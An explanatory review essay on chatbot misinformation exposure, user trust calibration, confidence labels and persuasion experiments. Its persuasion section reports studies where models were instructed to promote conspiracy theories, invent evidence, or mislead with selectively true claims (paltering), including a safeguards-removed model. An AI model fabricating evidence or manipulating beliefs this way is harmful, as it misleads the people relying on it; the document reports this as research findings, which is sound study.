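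With 26 answers a week from gpt-5-main, a user would see about 16 incorrect claims and 3 answers with a major error. These figures are probably too high for a typical user, because many messages ask for help with things like code or the wording of an email. Still, they suggest that ordinary errors are not a negligible part of the false content users see, though most are minor. There is no matching figure for the pages these users would otherwise have read, and NPR's comparison with search engines covered only state propaganda.

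Independent researchers have graded real conversations too, but with older models or very small samples. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) checked 800 answers that people had received from various models between April and August 2023. They marked 251 (31.4%) as hallucinations, but they counted answers that ignored the question, such as one that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it. Only 157 answers, or 19.6% of the total, conflicted with facts.

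In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between models and people from many countries. Most were about subjects such as recipes, travel, feelings or morals. Twelve responses made factual claims, and 9 of them contained at least one error. With so few responses, the true share of factual responses with errors could plausibly be between about 47% and 91%. Most of the errors were believable, such as figures that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors.

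### What people ask about

Audits concentrate on news and politics, which make up a small part of what people ask. Zu used models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition was broad enough to include a question about how to claim a benefit. People who checked 3,000 messages found that the classifier had missed 99 of the 1,287 political ones and wrongly flagged 355 of the 1,713 others, so the true share may be below 3.9%.

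Most of the political use was practical. Users were looking for information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages, wanted help with writing in 13.0%, and wanted a document summarized, translated or otherwise processed in 11.8%. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, 3.3% of conversations were political, and 4.8% of those were about elections and voting. Multiplying the two gives

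3.3% × 4.8% ≈ 0.16%

or roughly 1 conversation in 630. So when Forum AI found flaws in 90% of answers about the American midterms, it was testing a kind of question that few users ask, at least on average over the two years or so that WildChat covers. The share presumably rises just before an election, which is when wrong answers about voting matter most.

Even if every political conversation in WildChat had been about a hoax, and chatbots had failed in 24% of them, these failures would have affected only about 0.8% of all conversations. That is well below the 4.8% of answers in which OpenAI's most accurate model made a major error. Hoaxes about health and celebrities would add to the total, but they would have to be very common to raise it to 4.8%.

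People ask about health more often than about elections. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers about 825,000 exchanges from 300 ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories. The most common topics were health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%). If auditors chose topics by how often people encounter them, they would probably put more effort into ordinary questions about symptoms and pensions than the published audits do.

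Political content appeared in 5.8% of WildChat conversations from sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 2.3% of those from North America. One explanation Zu considers is that chatbots substitute for political information that is scarce, censored or distrusted. If so, some of the people who ask chatbots about politics most often have the worst alternatives, and even a rather unreliable chatbot might reduce the number of false claims they see.

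### Exposure before chatbots

Earlier research on false content online found that people see less of it than public debate suggests. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. In a study that included television, fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet.

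Budak and colleagues think that people often get the wrong impression from numbers without denominators. For example, content from Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but it made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Exposure was also very uneven. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election, so the average user in that 1% saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average user outside it. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Budak and colleagues argue that most of this exposure came from people looking for such content, rather than from algorithms that pushed it on everyone.

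Researchers disagree about what follows from this. According to Scientific American, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature* as the review by Budak and colleagues called online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Serious harm is possible even when average exposure is low, since a few thousand heavily exposed people might refuse vaccines or turn violent. Budak and colleagues accept this and recommend focusing on the small groups who see the most false and extreme content. They also point out that most of the data come from the US and Western Europe, and that the problem may be worse elsewhere.

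### Whether chatbots follow the same pattern

Like earlier false content, hoaxes repeated by chatbots may well reach mainly people who already believe them. A user usually has to bring up a hoax before a chatbot repeats it, and people who already believe a false story are more likely to ask a leading question about it. The Reuters Institute's finding that people at the political extremes use chatbots more for news is consistent with this. Simon, Altay and Mercier similarly argued that demand limits how much AI-made misinformation people consume.

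Suppose 1,000 people each ask chatbots 100 questions, 100 of the 100,000 questions are built around hoaxes, and the chatbots fail on 24 of those. The overall failure rate is 0.024%. But if ten people asked all of the hoax questions, they would see an average of 2.4 failures each and the other 990 would see none, so the overall rate would not describe either group.

Demand doesn't limit ordinary errors in the same way, so anyone who asks enough questions will get some, whatever their politics. Heavy users will see more errors but also more true answers, so the share of false claims in what they read needn't rise. These errors should therefore be spread much more evenly than visits to fake news sites were. They're also harder to avoid, because a cautious reader can stay away from a disreputable website but can't get a chatbot's right answers without risking wrong ones.

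So the earlier findings are a reasonable guide to hoaxes but a poor one to everyday mistakes. This conclusion is partly inferred from how people use chatbots, not measured. To test it, researchers would need to grade a large sample of answers and link them to individual users, which would show whether 1% of users see most of the errors or everyone sees a few.

### Why exposure is hard to measure

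Chatbot conversations are private, and the companies that hold the records publish little about errors in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factuality tests on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use, so outsiders can't use those rates in the formula.

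The public collections aren't representative. Zu found political content in 3.3% of WildChat conversations but in 18.7% of conversations that users chose to publish through a share link. Nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users have only one conversation in it, according to Karnam and colleagues, and people who know that strangers will read their messages may avoid embarrassing subjects.

Donated histories avoid part of this problem, because people wrote the messages before anyone asked for them. In Europe, data protection law lets users request their own records from OpenAI and pass them on. The donors in Karnam's study averaged about 27 exchanges a week, close to OpenAI's figure of 26. But they were paid volunteers from a survey platform, and each had at least 100 conversations. Only four of the 300 were 65 or older, and people with something to hide probably didn't volunteer.

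Surveys are easier to run but depend on people noticing errors, so people who are fooled will report fewer of them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from chatbots in the previous 30 days, most of them "sometimes" or "rarely". Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of the American adults who use chatbots for news reported seeing information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. Survey answers can also be far too high. Budak and colleagues note that Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, which is far above anything researchers have measured.

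*UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which uses simulated participants to find weaknesses in planned studies, describes a questionnaire that asked people how often they had encountered AI-made misinformation but never tested whether they could recognize it. The simulated participants' reasoning showed that they couldn't. The proposed fix was one scored question using material already in the study, which would at least show whose reports to take seriously.

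Most of the older studies labelled whole websites as trustworthy or untrustworthy instead of judging individual claims. Budak and colleagues explain that this can overcount false content, because untrustworthy sites also publish true articles, and undercount it, because researchers miss some untrustworthy sites and some false articles on trustworthy ones. The method is useless for chatbots, because a browser record shows that someone visited ChatGPT but not whether the answers they got were correct.

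Researchers therefore have to grade claims one at a time, and there are too many for people to check. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher found that models did not yet perform well enough as automatic detectors of hallucinations. Even a fairly good grader can exaggerate exposure when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that the grader catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag

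0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%

of all claims, and more than half of those will be true. If f is the share that the grader flags, h the share of false claims it catches, and a the share of true claims it wrongly flags, the corrected error rate is

(f − a) / (h − a)

Here that gives (8.75 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 5%, as it should. But h and a have to come from human judgments of similar claims, and the three people who graded the 2023 conversations agreed only moderately about which answers contained hallucinations.

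Some of the disagreement is about what counts as true. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale came across "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources repeat. A grader who checks one against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* may mark it as correct. In another of their conversations, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, got accurate replies and considered them propaganda. In a survey, that user would presumably have reported seeing misinformation.

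People are usually using newer models by the time researchers have graded a set of conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In OpenAI's chart, the share of answers with a major error fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for gpt-5-main, so an estimate based on the older model would have been nearly double the newer model's rate. Data on what people ask about should stay accurate longer than error rates, although the subjects also change as people find new uses for chatbots.

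Finally, people may read AI-written text without realizing it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* found that many people see AI-written search answers, but the 10% figure for news covers only standalone chatbots. By March 2026, Google had introduced AI Overviews in every market in the Institute's survey except France, though it restricts them for breaking news. Someone who reads a summary at the top of a search page could sincerely tell a pollster that they never get news from AI. Donated ChatGPT histories don't include these summaries either, so researchers would need recordings of the search pages people see to count them.

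## Whether people's trust in chatbots tracks accuracy

A false answer adds to the public's false beliefs only if a reader accepts it. Readers would benefit if they accepted a chatbot's true answers and rejected its false ones, and people have long practice at doing something similar with what other people tell them.

### Taking someone's word

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from what other people say, which philosophers call testimony. Speakers make mistakes and sometimes lie, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) discusses when someone's word alone justifies a belief. Reductionists think a listener needs other grounds for trusting the speaker, such as having found them reliable in the past. Anti-reductionists think testimony can justify belief by itself, so a listener may believe a stranger's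 directions unless something seems wrong.

People have more reason to trust a speaker who is sincere, is in a position to know, and will have to answer for a mistake. A pharmacist who says that two medicines are safe to take together presumably believes it, has trained for years, and could lose her licence for being careless.

A chatbot can be competent, at least on subjects where it is usually right. It can be sincere only in a limited sense, such as giving the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. It is even harder to see how a chatbot could be answerable for what it says. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that philosophers usually require a testifier to have intentions, be open to judgment as a responsible agent, and be something a person can trust. He draws on Annette Baier's point that a machine we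 rely on can disappoint us but, unlike a person, cannot betray us. If a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most philosophers who have noticed the gap in responsibility for what chatbots say hold the chatbot's owner responsible. The paper objects that users can't make sense of a conversation without holding the chatbot itself responsible. That may be true of how conversations feel, but it doesn't give the chatbot any standing that it could lose by being wrong.

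Training also removes much of the information people use to judge a human source. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that a model will preserve the general patterns of what people say better than it preserves who said it, where it came from, or what evidence counted against it. A pharmacist's advice and a stranger's guess on a forum may both have shaped the same sentence in a chatbot's answer, and the reader can't tell how much each contributed.

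### Speaker or instrument

Whether chatbots make assertions is a separate question from whether they are reliable. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to think that they make assertions. Post-training can give a model the function of producing true sentences, chatbots behave differently when stating facts than when writing fiction, and they explain, defend and retract what they have written.

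According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) object that an asserter must be open to sanction. Listeners must track its credibility, it must be sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since users notice which ones are reliable and human ratings shape their training. But a thermometer would also meet them if it had a button for reporting bad readings that made it clean and recalibrate itself after enough presses. Nobody thinks such a thermometer makes assertions, and the reason seems to be that losing credibility would not be bad for it.

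One compromise is that the company speaks through the chatbot, as a father speaks through his eight-year-old daughter when he sends her to the shop to ask for flour. But the father knows what he wants her to say, while nobody at the company has seen the chatbot's answer about the two medicines. Williams and Bayne prefer to compare chatbots to toddlers. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, which they call "proto-assertion", although she may only partly understand the words and the rules for using them.

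The alternative is to treat the output as a reading from an instrument. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguishes sources we treat as informants, whose sincerity and standing to know matter to us, from those we treat as mere instruments, which we check for calibration, not honesty.

An anti-reductionist might allow users to believe chatbots by default if chatbots make assertions, but if they are instruments, users need a track record first. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that predicts how long a cycle will take. Its owner can compare the predicted time with the actual time and soon learns how far to trust the predictions. But a person who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened will probably never find out whether the answer was right.

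The instrument view seems the safer guide, since default trust between people depends partly on speakers having something to lose. But it is hard to follow because a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, answers questions about everything, and a good record on capital cities is little evidence of accuracy on drug doses. People also tend to generalize about models as they would about a person, according to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*. If a friend is fussy about grammar, you might expect her to be good at constructing sentences too, and you would probably be right, but the same inference can fail with a model.

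### What users infer from the wording

Without a track record, users can judge an answer only by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how well they do this, and has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers gave 301 American adults 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

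The researchers also recorded the model's own confidence, which users never see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true".

They then compared both kinds of confidence with the facts in two ways. The first is calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

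ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. If people give 80% confidence to a group of answers and only 50% are right, that bin is off by 30 points. The second measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

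Participants were much worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They also discriminated only slightly better than chance:

| Answers from | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The overconfidence finding is the less secure of the two. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would look overconfident on these questions even if their usual trust was sensible. The discrimination score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. It shows that the models had information about which answers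 were doubtful, but their usual explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants' confidence was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random.

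Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, so that a doubtful answer came with "I am not sure" and a confident one with "I am sure". Both gaps narrowed. However, no participant used a chatbot that hedged appropriately throughout, and people who did might learn to rely on the hedges more.

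Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an option themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those same questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one, because they had only their own knowledge and the model's response to draw on. Outside an experiment, a person who reads "I am not sure" can ask a pharmacist, so this result probably understates how useful a good hedge is.

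### Confidence labels

A chatbot can signal doubt by hedging or with a separate label beside its answer. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong in ways that could matter, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. Some participants also saw a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", while others saw no indicator.

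On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a difference of about the same size. Marking an answer as low confidence lowered its rating whether it was correct or wrong, with no sign of a larger effect on wrong answers.

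That is what one should expect, because the researchers assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answers were right. An indicator can only improve people's judgement if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. The small size of the effect is more discouraging, since people rated even answers marked as low confidence well above the middle of the scale.

This may be partly because people interpret confidence labels differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. That last interpretation would lead a user to check less.

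When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between kinds of indicator disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. People evidently adjust their trust when they learn whether an answer is right, but in ordinary use nobody tells them.

The experiment measured what people thought of an answer, not whether they would act on it, so it can't show whether labels would stop anyone from taking the wrong dose.

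### A warning on 100 answers

People can accept a false answer (overtrust) or reject a true one (undertrust), and a measure that reduces one error can increase the other. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them true, and a reader accepts 90% of both the true and the false answers, which is 81 true and 9 false. If the company adds a general warning that AI makes mistakes and acceptance falls to 60% for both, the reader accepts 3 fewer false answers but also 27 fewer true ones. If the company instead adds hedges that appear mostly on false answers, the reader might still accept 81 true answers but only 4 false ones.

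| | True accepted | False accepted | True rejected | False rejected | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| General warning | 54 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 58 |
| Selective hedges | 81 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 87 |

The general warning prevents three false beliefs but also 27 true ones. It doesn't make the reader better at telling true answers from false ones, since 90% of the answers they accept are true both before and after the warning. With the selective hedges, 95% are true. Measuring only belief in falsehoods would make the general warning look successful, because that belief falls by a third.

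A general warning could still help if false beliefs were harmful enough. If each one does k times as much harm as a true belief does good, the reader's total is 81 − 9k without the warning and 54 − 6k with it, so the warning helps only when k is more than 9. That may be realistic for drug doses, but both totals are then negative, and the reader would do better to ignore the chatbot altogether. For the same reason, a model that loses 9 points for each error should decline to answer unless it is more than 90% sure.

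Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many wrong answers people stopped accepting, how many correct ones they rejected, and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Sources that nobody opens

Readers can check a link, but not a confidence label. Earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues review suggest that people who verified an answer's sources got better at judging when they could rely on it, though they still relied on some wrong answers. But providing sources also made people more confident and seemed to make the answer more credible. In another experiment, participants often didn't open the links.

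If readers don't open a link, it is only a cue to trust the answer, like the length of an explanation. One interviewee thought links made it seem as though the chatbot "actually went in and did research". Among the health Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues tested, those without citations were about as accurate as the rest, so readers who trusted an answer because it had citations would not have got more accurate information.

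Warren's team surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time. This is hard to reconcile with how seldom people open links in experiments, although the survey also counted looking something up elsewhere or asking a friend as checking. People may also remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't. A different layout might encourage checking. In one fact-checking experiment, people engaged more with evidence when it was in a drop-down panel beside the answer than when it was behind a link to another page.

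### Whether seeing a mind raises trust

A common fear is that people trust chatbots too much because they see them as somewhat like people. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested part of this. In November 2024, they showed 470 American adults either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far models had each of 40 mental capacities.

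People already thought that models could do things like remember and reason, but hardly any thought they could feel tired. The video presenting models as companions raised average ratings for cognitive capacities from 4.47 in the other groups to 5.00, and for emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15. It didn't raise trust in models' outputs, which averaged 4.31 among participants who saw it and 4.77 among those who saw models presented as tools. That makes some sense, since a companion can be pleasant without being a good source of medical information.

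Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 604 new participants and added a measure of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city where diving is banned.

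The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to models, but it had no clear effect on how much they relied on them. In every group, participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time. The result may not extend to people who have talked to the same chatbot regularly for a year, since the experiment used one short video and eight questions that participants had no reason to care about.

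Participants did rely less on responses that contradicted themselves. They agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the inconsistent ones, and those who had seen models presented as machines agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent ones. Correctness made no reliable difference. Participants agreed with 71% of the correct responses and 80% of the wrong ones, so they got about 45% of the questions right, no better than chance.

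Spotting contradictions couldn't help here, because the researchers made them equally common in right and wrong responses. The machine video therefore made people more cautious but no better at judging Theta. The video might help more with real chatbots, if their wrong answers contain contradictions more often than their right ones.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

Self-correction is a more direct remedy, at least for errors that the chatbot or its maker discovers. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk, shared its favourite food and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is exceptionally rich in iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the myth.

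All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 after a self-correction, 4.79 after a correction by Dr. Kerry and 4.76 after one by the web page. The gaps in ratings of its expertise were similar. Several participants took Drew's self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one said it had reinforced their trust.

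Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility. Their evidence is incomplete because the study had no group in which Drew left its error uncorrected and none in which Drew made no error. It also isn't obvious that the higher rating is the right one, since all three groups had met the same chatbot making the same kind of mistake. Seeing Drew correct itself gives users reason to expect it to correct some future errors, but doesn't show them how many it will make. Users who trust Drew more because it corrected itself may also check its next answer less.

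The more socially attached people felt to the chatbot, Drew, the more their belief in the myth changed, but only when Drew delivered the correction. The correction was always true in this experiment, so the attachment helped users.

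## Whether chatbots change what people believe

A chatbot can change someone's mind in three different situations: a campaign has told it to persuade people, someone asks a question in good faith and gets a partly wrong answer, or someone looking for something else glances at a machine-written summary.

The worry about public belief mainly concerns people who ask sincere questions or glance at summaries, yet most of the large experiments test models instructed to persuade. This is partly because researchers who decide what a model will argue know which belief to measure before and after. An unintended error could be about anything, so it is hard to prepare the right question.

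### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated it again after the chat, which typically lasted five to ten minutes. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

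One participant put the chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour at 49%. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, the participant put it at 99%.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points. The last column gives the share of false claims among the checkable supporting claims the model made when promoting the theory, as scored by another model with web access.

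| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a stronger belief in one was nearly always a less accurate belief. In the first experiment, with the safeguards removed, belief rose about as much when the model argued for a theory as it fell when the model argued against it, so on average the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

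OpenAI's standard safeguards made hardly any difference. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

A simple instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments worked much better. In 14.8% of these conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the remaining conversations, then

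0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6

which makes x about 7.9. So of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6, roughly 3 points came from the model not carrying out its instructions and 4 from its making a weaker case when it did. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the non-compliance, but this rough calculation suggests that the loss of false evidence mattered at least as much.

Accurate claims can still mislead. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by about 11 points. A model can stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, which the researchers call paltering. In the fourth experiment, the share of false claims was half as large for Claude as for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief more. Someone who checked each claim in such a conversation could find little wrong and still miss that its conclusion was false.

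GPT-5.2, also in the fourth experiment, promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points. Whether a leading model will promote conspiracy theories on request therefore seems to depend on how its developer trained it, and three of the four developers had not prevented their models from doing so.

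Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. The case for it had much smaller effects. Public support rose by about 9 points after chats with Claude or Grok, which could be chance. People who privately come to half-believe something apparently hesitate to say so in public, which would slow the spread of false beliefs.

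Before participants left, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the earlier false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The chemtrails believer finished at 10%.

These conditions were close to ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, and the correcting model was given the whole conversation, including the instructions to deceive. In ordinary use, people who get a false answer rarely learn that it was false, let alone which parts were wrong.

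### Why these conversations persuade

A chatbot might change minds because people defer to a machine they consider neutral, because the conversation is friendly, because its answers are long, or because it supplies evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by removing one feature at a time. Their participants mostly believed their conspiracy theory, with an average rating of about 81 out of 100, whereas participants in the other experiments were uncertain.

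A standard debunking conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about as large when the model was told to inform rather than persuade (11.6), when its answers were half as long (13.8), and when participants thought they were in a debate (11.9). But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, and a chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, lowered belief by 1.4 points.

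That is good evidence that facts matter most, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects from other things. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points or more, over half the total effect. A friendly manner could have contributed 2 or 3 points without being detected.

Political opinions seem to work similarly. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points further than a 200-word message it had written, a gain of 41%, and with GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. The message alone therefore had about 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5, not far from the 79% in *Just the Facts*.

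Of eight strategies, giving people a lot of information worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

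Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. A model that has to fit 25 claims into nine minutes may run out of good ones and start using bad ones, so the inaccuracy could be a by-product of quantity. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lies persuade better than facts. The accurate conversations that still promoted conspiracy theories fit this explanation, since people seem to be moved by the supply of relevant-looking evidence, which they can't check while they are chatting.

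Information-heavy instructions may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instructions of this kind and found no overall gain in persuasiveness, and GPT-4.1 became clearly less persuasive.

Their study is more valuable for comparing chatbots with an ordinary source, which persuasion experiments usually don't do. On whether immigrants in the US illegally should be eligible for lower in-state college fees, a real campaign advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study. But the advertisements lasted under a minute, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and over 600 words from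 the model, so it isn't clear that the chatbots were more persuasive per minute.

### What people learn when they ask

None of these results shows what happens when people simply want to know something. The largest trial of this is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In it, 1,147 British adults rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then spent nearly 20 minutes researching two of those topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

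Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less on the topics they had researched. They improved by nearly the same amount, and the chatbot users finished slightly sooner. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concern about chatbots' effects on politics may be somewhat exaggerated.

This trial is the best available evidence against the worry's fourth premise, that people would otherwise have got something better, but it is less conclusive than the title suggests. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the scale used in the statistical analysis. Using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02 to this, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and they count the plausible range's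 inclusion of all those values as support for "no difference". Normally, that conclusion requires the whole range to lie within 0.05 of zero. The results are compatible with chatbots making research about a third less effective or half as effective again.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the false statements in advance. If GPT-4o had invented a figure for reoffending among released prisoners, participants might well have believed it, but the questions wouldn't have covered it. The trial shows that chatbots didn't spread the misinformation on the list, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they added errors of their own.

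The same feature may explain a puzzling result from another 1,711 participants. GPT-4o was instructed to argue for a randomly chosen view with some of them and to support the user's existing view with others. Neither version changed participants' beliefs in the listed statements more than the ordinary version did. A persuasive model can change someone's opinion on the claim it argues about without changing their beliefs about related facts. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, participants rated the exact claim the model had argued about.

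The products have also changed since the trial, when the chatbots couldn't search the web and the search group had no AI summaries. Most people now have chatbots that can search the web and search pages that begin with an AI summary, so a repeat of the trial would compare much more similar products.

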